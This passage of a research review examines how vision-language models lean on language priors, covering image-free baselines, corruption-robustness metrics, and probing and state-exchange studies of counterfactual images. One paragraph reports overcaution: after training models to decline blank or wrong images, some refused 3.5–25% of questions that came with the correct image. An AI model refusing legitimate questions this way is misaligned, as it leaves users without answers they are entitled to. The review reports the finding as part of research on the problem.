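| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
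| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Asadi and colleagues report that image-free accuracy was larger than the image gain for every model on every benchmark, but by their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The comparison means little on VQA-RAD, which has only yes/no questions, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the image can add at most 50 points to that. Still, every model scored well above chance without images, so the text of these benchmarks clearly reveals a lot about the answers.

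ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model with no vision encoder on 100,000 of its training questions. On the held-out test, the model ranked first, ahead of all the large VLMs and more than 10% above the average radiologist. Because it was fine-tuned on questions from the same source, its rank shows that the dataset contains strong regularities, but not that the VLMs or the radiologists were using them.

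The paper also proposes cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. Many may have been removed because of lucky guesses, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

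### The effect of the instruction

To find out which questions can be answered without the image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

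They suggest that a model that responds as if it had an image can use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked it to give a reason for its choice, which may have affected the answers. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training.

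A benchmark therefore has no single image-free accuracy, even for one model. The score depends on whether the prompt states that the image is missing and on what replaces the image. In the geometry experiments of Ye and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 6.8% with no image and 9.0% with a grey one. A low score under one instruction does not rule out cues in the text, because the model may use them under another instruction or after training on the text alone. Studies need to report the exact prompt, and two image gains are comparable only if the prompts were the same.

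Prior adherence also varies with the prompt. Ma and colleagues lowered it from 42.7% to 40.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B by telling the model to focus on the image first. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 47.7%.

### One image, several questions

Another approach is to keep the image and change the question. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images with their questions from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. The "question-guided" question rewrites the original to make it harder. The "subquestion-guided" question combines simpler questions about details of the image, and the "multi-signal" question does the same but also draws on the original. Gemini wrote the "vision-grounded" question from the image alone. The table shows five of the eleven models' accuracy when given the image.

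| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-9B | InternVL3.5-8B | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 61.1% | 69.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-signal | 58.5% | 49.4% | 58.7% | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Subquestion-guided | 53.3% | 49.4% | 56.8% | 28.9% | 22.6% |
| Question-guided | 46.1% | 46.3% | 45.7% | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| Vision-grounded | 35.9% | 33.3% | 42.0% | 15.9% | 10.0% |

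All eleven models did worst on the vision-grounded questions. Singla and colleagues take the drop as a first sign that models rely on the wording of the original questions, but their control makes this unlikely to be the main reason. Without the images, six open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions. If Qwen3.5-9B could answer at most 9% of them from the text, losing all those correct answers would explain at most 9 points of its 27-point drop. The vision-grounded questions may be harder. They may also be less clear, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to them, compared with 12% to 22% for the other variants.

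The wording could still matter in combination with the image, for example by directing the model to the right part of it, and a test without images cannot detect this. The benchmark does show that the text of a question can be of very little help on its own, at least for these six models. Accuracy without images was far higher in the study by Asadi and colleagues, whose benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions with fixed options.

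### Why training may tolerate a model that ignores the image

VLMs learn to answer by minimising the average of $-\log p(a\mid v,q)$, where $a$ is now the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses on this measure if it ignores the image. The best possible model reaches a loss of $H(a\mid v,q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both image and question are known. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(a\mid q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

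$$H(a\mid q)-H(a\mid v,q)=I(a;v\mid q).$$

If the question already makes the answer predictable, this difference is small, and a model can nearly minimise the loss without using the image. In the ostrich example, 95% have two visible legs and 5% have one. If the image always makes the answer clear, a perfect model has a loss of zero, while a model that has learned only these frequencies has an average loss of 0.20 (with natural logarithms). A model that assigns equal probability to both answers has a loss of 0.69, so learning the frequencies alone achieves 71% of the possible improvement. In a perfectly balanced pair, as in the design of VQA v2, learning the frequencies would not reduce the loss.

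The argument assumes that $I(a;v\mid q)$ is small, but its size varies a great deal with the data. In ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues examined, the image raised models' accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. They note that such gains don't estimate $I(a;v\mid q)$ itself. The gains also describe test questions rather than the models' training data.

Even where the premise holds, the loss is slightly lower for the model that uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that training might fail to find that model because the language model's long pretraining gives the text an initial advantage, so little of the training signal reaches the visual side. This hypothesis is not part of the proof.

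Their second argument does not depend on that premise. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the loss does not constrain how a model responds to them. The model may well answer as if it had the kind of image that usually comes with the question, which would explain the mirages. To test this, they trained models on the same questions with correct, blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the target for blank and wrong ones. They also added a preliminary stage that trained the connector to match questions with their images. In 15 training runs with ten different models, the two stages together lowered the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on refusals without the altered images did not have this effect. The models also became too cautious. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they refused 3.5–25% of the questions that came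 with the correct image.

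## How language priors can pass for visual robustness

Suppose a model answers a share $\lambda$ of a benchmark's questions from their text, whatever the image shows, and a fraction $t$ of those answers are right. On the other questions it uses the image, and its accuracy $u(s)$ depends on the severity $s$ of the corruption. Its overall accuracy is

$$A(s)=\lambda t+(1-\lambda)\,u(s).$$

The first term is the same at every severity, so the drop from clean images ($s=0$) is

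$$A(0)-A(s)=(1-\lambda)\,[u(0)-u(s)].$$

If accuracy falls by 30 points on the questions that involve the image, it falls by 27 points overall when $\lambda$ is 10% but by only 12 points when $\lambda$ is 60%, even though the model's vision is equally fragile in both cases.

Image-free accuracy, written $A_\varnothing$, offers a way to correct for this. Without images, the model still gets $\lambda t$ from the text, and it guesses some of the other questions correctly, at a rate $u_\varnothing$. Its image gain is therefore $(1-\lambda)[u(0)-u_\varnothing]$, and dividing the drop by the image gain removes $\lambda$:

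$$\frac{A(0)-A(s)}{A(0)-A_\varnothing}=\frac{u(0)-u(s)}{u(0)-u_\varnothing}.$$

This is the share of the image gain that the corruption destroys.

### A reversed ranking

The correction can change which of two models looks more robust, as an invented example shows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 72% | 66% |
| Accuracy, no images | 60% | 25% |
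| Share of accuracy kept | 90% | 82.5% |
| Image gain, clean images | 20 points | 55 points |
| Image gain, corrupted images | 12 points | 41 points |
| Share of image gain kept | 60% | 75% |

Model A keeps more of its accuracy than model B, even though it keeps less of the accuracy that came from the images. Effective robustness doesn't capture this loss, because the two models have the same reference accuracy and A comes out 6 points ahead.

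A does answer more questions about corrupted images correctly on this benchmark, but its lead may disappear on questions whose text reveals less about the answer. If guessing never works and both models are always right when they answer from the text, $\lambda$ is 60% for A and 25% for B. If the answer frequencies then change so that text-based answers are right only half the time, A scores 42% on corrupted images and B scores 53.5%.

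One weakness of the corrected figures is that they cover different questions for each model. A uses the image for 40 of every 100 questions and B for 75, and A's 40 may be harder. On these questions, A's accuracy falls from 50% to 30% and B's from about 73% to 55%, so both lose almost the same number of points. A fairer comparison would use only questions that neither model can answer from the text, although lucky guesses make such questions hard to identify.

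### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that a model with a degraded image handles the text-based questions as it would with no image. But a degraded image can mislead the model, for example if a blurred tractor looks like a car, and accuracy can then fall below the image-free level. A model may also refuse to answer when given a blurred image but invent an answer when given no image.

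Zhou and colleagues ran a text-only control alongside their blur experiment, so we can try the correction on real models. The table covers all 42,078 questions. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Images without colour | 61.1% | 63.7% | 51.8% |
| Strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
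| No images | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy kept at strongest blur | 57% | 50% | 64% |
| Image gain kept at strongest blur | 8% | −12% | 3% |
| Image gain kept without colour | 87% | 85% | 86% |

Under the strongest blur, all three models fall close to their accuracy without images. LLaVA loses the least and keeps the largest share of its accuracy because images had added only 20.5 points to its score, compared with about 30 for the Qwen models. This result is therefore weak evidence about LLaVA's vision. Removing colour also lowers LLaVA's score by the fewest points, but all three models lose about the same share of the points that images had added.

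The correction can fail, as it does for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model scored lower with blurred images than with no images, so its share of image gain kept is negative and can't sensibly be interpreted as a measure of remaining vision.

More basically, $\lambda$ need not be constant. A model might read every clear image properly and rely on the text only when the image becomes unreadable. It could then score the same in all three conditions as a model that never used the image for those questions.

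### Answers that survive blur

Zhou and colleagues counted how many individual answers stayed the same as they blurred an image. They used eight sizes of blur kernel, the square over which the software averages neighbouring pixels. The sizes ranged from 1 by 1, which leaves the image unchanged, to 61 by 61.

An answer counts as unchanged only if it matches the original at every blur level. If a model answers A on the clear image, C at a middle level and A again at the strongest blur, the last answer doesn't count. Let $a_i$ be the answer at level $i$, with $a_1$ for the clear image. The rule is

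$$C_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a_1 \text{ for every } j\le i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows averages over the twelve benchmarks, each with equal weight, so the losses differ from those over all questions together.

| At the strongest blur | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the original | 49.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
| Answer never changed | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
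| Loss of accuracy (points) | 22.8 | 28.4 | 12.4 |

LLaVA loses the least accuracy and changes the fewest answers. A conventional robustness test would rank it first, but Zhou and colleagues point out that both results may reflect lower sensitivity to visual detail. Unchanged answers can also be wrong. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level, though the correct answer was "grains". Its explanations were at first descriptions of the picture, but later ones were based on the general knowledge that cows eat hay.

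However, the percentage of unchanged answers isn't an estimate of $\lambda$. One reason is that large areas of colour survive even strong blur and may be enough to tell a beach from a forest, so some unchanged answers are justified.

A model can also match its original answer by accident. Zhou and colleagues calculate that independent guesses on a yes/no question would match it at all seven blurred levels with a probability of $(1/2)^7$, or less than 1%. But requiring a match at every level is much less effective at excluding a fixed fallback, such as answering "no" to every unreadable image.

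The selection effect that Zhou and colleagues warn about is large on RePOPE. At the strongest blur, overall accuracy is 56.8%. The half of the answers that stayed the same are 93.3% accurate and contribute about 47 of those percentage points, so the half that changed are only about 20% accurate. Selecting the changed answers pushes accuracy far below guessing because most of the original answers were right, and changing a right answer to a yes/no question makes it wrong.

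The accuracy of the unchanged answers is more informative when compared across models. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues covered 25%, 50% and then 75% of each image with grey squares. LLaVA again changed the fewest answers, keeping 65.0% throughout, compared with 48.1% for the smaller Qwen model and 53.4% for the larger one. If clear visual evidence makes an answer stable, stable answers should be right more often than the rest. On the clean images, they were right more often by about 18 percentage points for both Qwen models but only about 8 for LLaVA. LLaVA's stability therefore seems to depend less on good evidence than that of the Qwen models.

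### Corruption benchmarks reread

Most tests of robustness to corruption compare a model's behaviour on clean and damaged images. *R-Bench* (2024) compares performance on reference and distorted images. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) measures how consistent a model's outputs remain, but a model that wrote the same caption for every photograph would also be perfectly consistent. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 types of corruption and 34 capabilities. This breakdown can show which capabilities suffer most, but researchers would also need to test each capability without images to tell whether a small drop comes from robust vision or predictable questions.

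A small drop in score on corrupted images doesn't always come from language priors. *Dysca* (2024) found that corruption changed every model's score by less than 1% and described this as robustness. But printing misleading text on the images lowered GPT-4o's score from 75.69 to 56.10. This shows that GPT-4o was using the images, so the corruptions may have been too mild to affect its score much.

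Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) do report image-free accuracy in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested eleven models on 49 types of corruption, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. They used 869 MMBench questions on general perception and reasoning, and 532 university-level questions from MMMU-Pro with ten options each. They also divide each drop by the image gain, as in the formula above. The table shows three of the models, with image-free accuracy and mean drop calculated from the published figures.

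| Benchmark and model | Clean | No image | Image gain (points) | Mean drop (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 40.2% | 48.2 | 1.9 | 3.9% |
| MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 47.7 | 1.7 | 3.5% |
| MMBench, Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 44.1 | 2.8 | 6.4% |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 24.4% | 7.1 | −0.5 | −6.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 23.7% | 17.0 | 2.1 | 12.1% |
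| MMMU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 33.0% | 22.2% | 10.8 | 2.6 | 24.2% |

Gemma loses nearly the same number of points on both benchmarks, but that loss is a small part of what the images contribute on MMBench and almost a quarter of it on MMMU-Pro. Across the nine models in the main comparison, images add an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a 3-point drop is about 6% of the average gain on MMBench and about 25% on MMMU-Pro.

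The reversal in the invented example also occurs in these data. One corruption enlarges the image by interpolation, and at its highest setting it lowers accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 5.6 points for Molmo2-8B and 9.3 for InternVL3.5-14B. Molmo2 keeps more of its accuracy than InternVL3.5 (82% against 78%) but less of its image gain (24% of 7.4 points against 38% of 15.1). The ranking by image gain is uncertain, because Molmo2's remaining gain amounts to about ten questions.

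The corrected figures are unreliable when the image gain is small. Two corruptions lower Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points, slightly more than its image gain of 7.1. Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two questions out of 532. Saxena and colleagues also take the model's negative average as confirmation that it hardly relies on images for reasoning tasks. However, an accuracy near 31% on 532 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, and every drop is measured from the same clean score. If that score were half a point too low by chance, this would explain the negative average.

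Some large drops in accuracy may even be signs of good vision. Flipping the images upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1, and mirroring them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers in every case. But if a cup is to the left of a plate, it is to the right in the mirror image, and a model that reports this correctly loses a point, while the score of a model that ignores the image doesn't change.

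Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. At the highest corruption severity, 4.5% of the answers on MMMU-Pro went from right to wrong and 2.8% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 1.7 points. The corrupted images clearly influenced the models despite the small drop.

Written reasoning also makes accuracy drops harder to interpret. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly and lost 0.5 points on average. The version trained to reason scored 50.0% and lost 3.8 points. Reasoning may have made the model more fragile, or it may have helped the model get more from the images, so that it had more accuracy to lose when they were damaged. Testing the reasoning version without images would help distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity applies to Sun and colleagues' finding that reasoning versions often lose more accuracy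 on damaged images.

### Removing questions that do not respond

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) had three small VLMs answer 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks under 19 types of corruption at five severities. They kept a question only if each model's answer varied with severity under at least one corruption. This left 1,750 questions. For the other 56%, at least one model's answer never varied with severity. They then narrowed the set to 849 by selecting for variable answers and diverse content.

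Many of the removed questions could contribute little to a measured drop because the models' answers to them were stable. Sui and colleagues mention text priors, visually simple questions and corruptions that don't affect the relevant detail as possible reasons for this stability. Their filter can't separate these reasons, so it also removes questions on which the models are robust because they process the images well. The drop on the remaining questions therefore overstates how fragile the models are on the original benchmarks. The new set is better suited to comparing models, although it also contains more questions about maps, charts and web pages than the original one.

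Sui and colleagues also examine the probabilities behind each answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on the clear image and 0.4 on a blurred one, with 0.2 for each of three other options. Its answer stays the same and accuracy doesn't change, but the model has lost most of its confidence. They measure this with the normalised entropy

$$S(p)=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

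where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $K$ is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally on the clear image too, $S$ rises from 0.31 to 0.96. A model that takes its answer from the text alone would show no such change, so this measure can detect some visual influence that accuracy misses.

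### Blurred images and scrambled text

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) studied how a model's preference shifts from image to text as the image gets worse. They gave four VLMs 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. For example, the image shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as grey. They blurred the image at six levels, from none to very strong, and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from none to all. They tested all 36 combinations.

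Neither answer counts as correct. The measure is the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to the text's answer $a_T$ over the image's answer $a_V$:

$$s_J=\ln\frac{P(a_T\mid \text{text, image, question})}{P(a_V\mid \text{text, image, question})}.$$

Blurring the image moved the preference towards the text, and scrambling the passage moved it towards the image. The shift was mostly gradual, but on scanned documents even the mildest blur changed Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text, probably because it made the details illegible.

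A simple rule predicted most of the variation:

$$s_J\approx\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model's log odds given only the question, so it directly measures the language prior. The evidence $e_T$ is the change in the log odds when the model gets the passage alone, and $e_V$ is the change when it gets the image alone. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for each model and dataset.

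Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the preferences for new questions with both degraded. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source gives the more confident answer explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, which suggests that the models combine the sources instead of choosing one. The same weights predicted preferences almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels and used passages that gave the answer weaker support.

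Text therefore gains influence under blur without any change in its weight, because the image's evidence $e_V$ shrinks and the passage and the prior decide more of the answer. A model can also favour the text while giving the image more weight. On street scenes and similar photographs, Qwen3.5-4B's weight for text was about two thirds of its weight for images. But the passages supplied 2.9 times as much evidence as the images on average, so they contributed nearly twice as much to the preference.

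Relying more on text as the image degrades can be rational. If the passage and the image are conditionally independent given the answer, Bayes' rule gives this formula with both weights equal to 1. An unreadable image then has an $e_V$ of zero and should have no influence.

Even an ideal observer would look robust if the answers were predictable. In a test where 95 of 100 ostriches have two visible legs and the rest have one, the observer gets every answer right when the photographs are sharp. When they are completely blurred, it answers "two" every time and scores 95%, a drop of 5 points. If half of the ostriches had one visible leg, the same observer, with the same vision and reasoning, would drop from 100% to 50%.

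The four VLMs are not ideal observers, and Barua and colleagues don't claim that they behave optimally. With both weights set to 1, the rule explained 14 to 32 percentage points less of the variance than it did with fitted weights, and two models consistently gave images more weight than text. The good fit also doesn't show that the evidence itself is sound, because $e_T$ and $e_V$ come from the model's own probabilities. A model that remained confident about an unreadable photograph could follow the rule perfectly and still be unreasonable.

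The experiment also varied the evidence but not the prior, so it doesn't show whether the rule holds when a sharp image contradicts something the model has learned, such as how many legs an ostrich has.

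## How language priors can conceal what the model has seen

Language priors can also make a model's vision look worse than it is. Suppose a model is asked how many legs an ostrich has in a picture that shows three, and its prior odds are 99 to 1 for "two" over "three". The evidence from the image favours "three" by 10 to 1 with encoder A and by 50 to 1 with encoder B. If the model combines prior and evidence by Bayes' rule, the odds for "two" are still about 10 to 1 with A and 2 to 1 with B, so it answers "two" both times. Encoder B's evidence is five times as strong, but a test that scores only the answers gives both encoders the same result, as if neither had detected the third leg.

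A wrong answer about an unusual image can therefore mean that the encoder missed the unusual detail, that the language model didn't use it, or that the language model used it but the prior outweighed it.

### Familiar subjects with one change

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark of counterfactual images, which are edited so that the correct answer differs from the familiar one. An image generator drew well-known animals from the side and then added one leg to each. People kept 91 clear results, 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. For flags, chess pieces and game boards, scripts made similarly small changes, such as adding a star or removing a row. The questions are neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?"), whereas some earlier benchmarks put the false expectation into the question.

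The table shows the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |
| Mean | 17.1% |

The illusions raise the mean accuracy because they come with yes/no questions, which a model can get right 50% of the time by guessing. Without the illusions, the mean is 11.4%. Overall, 75.7% of the answers matched the familiar count or fact.

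All five models scored 100% on unedited images of the same kinds of subject. This shows that they recognised the subjects, but it doesn't show that they could count, because a model can also score 100% by recognising a puma and recalling that pumas have four legs. We therefore can't tell from the fall from 100% to 17% whether the models failed to see the extra leg or saw it but didn't use it in their answers.

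Some further tests do point to the prior. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.1%, although the edited details were still there. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. But without the backgrounds, wrong answers other than the familiar one rose from about 7% to more than a quarter of all answers. Some of the models' trouble with counting apparently showed only when they stopped giving the familiar answer.

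The patterned grids show that the misleading expectation need not come from language. In each grid, one cell breaks a pattern that Vo and colleagues invented for the test, so the models could not have learned the expected count from text on the internet. Even so, 43% of the answers gave the count that the surrounding cells suggested.

Model size has no consistent effect across benchmarks. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones, but Ma and colleagues found that on ViSiP-Bench, larger Qwen2.5-VL models were less likely to repeat the answers they gave without the image. Training may matter more than size. Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, both trained to count, averaged 36% on VLMBias.

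The same paper reports that GPT-5 and Grok-4 also did poorly, but 17% probably no longer represents the best models. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects published scores, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on a benchmark it calls "Vlmsarebiased", presumably this one. The figure is second-hand, and the test conditions may have differed.

Vo and colleagues checked the encoders directly by training a linear probe on their features. The probe determined the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy, which is good evidence that the encoders usually encode the extra leg. This evidence covers only the animals, though, and since the same image generator added every extra leg, the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing.

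### Following the count through the layers

Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of images from VLMBias to trace the count inside the language model. Each pair had an ordinary picture, an edited version and one question for both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the edited picture as for the ordinary one. Replacing the question with an instruction to count changed little.

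They then trained a probe for each layer of the language model to read a count from 1 to 9. Each probe used the layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer. The training images were ordinary photographs in which the model had counted objects correctly, so the probes could not have learned to recognise VLMBias's edits.

When the 3B model gave the familiar count for an edited image, the probe for at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases. For the 7B model, the figure was 62.5%. These figures include only layers whose probes were more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In later layers, the familiar count became dominant. The criterion is fairly generous, because the true count has to pass 50% at only one of several layers. It would help to know how often a count that is neither true nor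 familiar passes the same threshold.

The next question was whether these internal changes affect the answer. For each pair, let $s_l$ be the probe's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) for the true count minus that for the familiar count at layer $l$, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own output. The effects of the edit are

$$u_l=s_l^{\text{edited}}-s_l^{\text{ordinary}},\qquad M=t^{\text{edited}}-t^{\text{ordinary}}.$$

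If the model uses what the probe finds at a layer, pairs with a larger $u_l$ should have a larger $M$. In the 3B model, a one-standard-deviation increase in $u_l$ was associated with an average increase in $M$ of 0.12 over layers 12 to 23 and 0.88 over layers 24 to 35. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B also showed a strong relationship only in later layers, starting 59% and 77% of the way through the language model, respectively.

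This part of the study is correlational, and some of the pattern is unavoidable because the model computes its output from the vector in the last layer, so a good probe there has to agree with the output. The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative. However, it is probably weak partly because the probes became accurate only after layer 16.

### Exchanging states between two images

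Zhou and colleagues then ran the 3B model on the ordinary picture but, at one layer, replaced the last token's vector with the one from a run on the edited picture. The remaining layers ran as usual. Each layer consists of an attention step, which draws on other tokens, and a step that processes each token separately. The table shows how far the replacement moved $t$ towards the true count, depending on where in the layer they made it.

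| Layer | Exchange before the layer | Exchange after attention | Exchange after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| 28 | 0.223 | 0.231 | 0.232 |

The effect more than triples during the attention step of layer 27 and reaches 0.301 after the final layer. This result is causal, because the two runs differed only in the vector that the researchers exchanged. From layer 27 onwards, the last token's vector therefore contains much more of the information about the edit that influences the answer.

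The exchange doesn't show that a prior suppresses this information in earlier layers. After an early exchange, the last token can still attend to the image tokens of the ordinary picture, and the information it retrieves may override the exchanged vector. The researchers also never varied the prior, and they ran the exchange in only one model.

After the final layer, the last token's vector alone determines the answer, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit on the output. Because $t$ is a difference between logits, this multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. If the odds for "two" legs were 99 to 1, adding a third leg would reduce them only to about 73 to 1. The typical failure in this model therefore seems to occur because the extra leg hardly influences the answer, not because an even stronger prior outweighs strong evidence.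 The effect varies considerably between pairs, however.

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on VLMBias pairs to train add-on matrices in the language model, which raised accuracy on the examples they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. The encoder's features stayed the same, so they must have contained enough information to distinguish many of the images. However, the model may have memorised some answers rather than learned to count, because its training images came from the same benchmark. Transferring only the trained model's middle layers to the original model raised accuracy to 24.3%, so the improvement depended on more than those layers.

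### Blue bananas

*Pixels versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a set of images in which familiar objects have the wrong colour or relative size. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) dispute that paper's claim that Qwen2-VL has a perceptual blind spot. They tested ten models on 493 of the colour images and used the logit lens to compare the pictured colour with the object's usual colour at each layer.

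At the final layer, the colour in the picture scored higher for 58% to 96% of the images, depending on the model. The models did far better here than on VLMBias, perhaps because recognising the colour of a banana is easier than counting the legs of a dog.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked whether the model's visual representations were weaker when it failed. They measured the distance between its internal vectors for the recoloured object and the ordinary one. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the average distance was 31.0 for the 356 images where the model answered with the picture's colour and 30.5 for the 137 where it answered with the usual colour. Probes for the colour were also about equally confident in both groups. This is good evidence that the colour information was available when the model gave the wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a partial exception because its distance was 20% larger for the successes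 than for the failures, but there were only 33 failures.

Their other evidence is less convincing. Across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly (0.85) with the gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer, but only weakly (0.20) with the strength of the visual representation. A model succeeds when the picture's colour has the higher score at that layer, so the first correlation is nearly true by definition. The second compares distances across models whose internal vectors differ greatly in scale. With only seven models, even a substantial correlation could also go undetected.

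They also replaced internal states, but in the opposite direction to Zhou and colleagues, inserting vectors from a model's run on the yellow banana while it processed the blue one. Replacing the vectors at all token positions changed the answer from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only those at the image tokens had most or all of this effect. Replacing only those at the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, and replacing only the one at the last token changed 0% to 1%.

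Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present this as causal support for their account, but the inserted vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana, so both the visual information and the prior favor "yellow". The experiment shows that the answer depends on the image tokens at that layer, but it can't show why a model with an intact representation of a blue banana answers "yellow".

The two exchange experiments are compatible. Changing the last token alone has little effect before that token has retrieved information from the image tokens. Zhou and colleagues found an effect in late layers, and they measured a shift in scores, which can be far too small to change an answer.

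The study also tried to correct the failures by adding a fixed direction to the models' internal vectors. The direction was the average difference between the vectors for recoloured and ordinary objects, or a version built from selected components. In three models, this raised accuracy on 293 held-out images by 1.4 to 3.8 points. These figures are for the best of five layers in each model, so they may be slightly too high. The interventions worked best in early layers, well before the picture's colour overtook the usual one in the logit lens.

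### When attention reaches the right place

Liu et al. give a similar account based on attention. They found that early layers of the language model attend mostly to text, while deeper layers attend to the relevant part of the image, often even when the answer is wrong. But attending to an ostrich's feet doesn't mean the model has registered how many there are. Their masking method, which improved accuracy, may also work partly by hiding the familiar context, as removing the background does on VLMBias.

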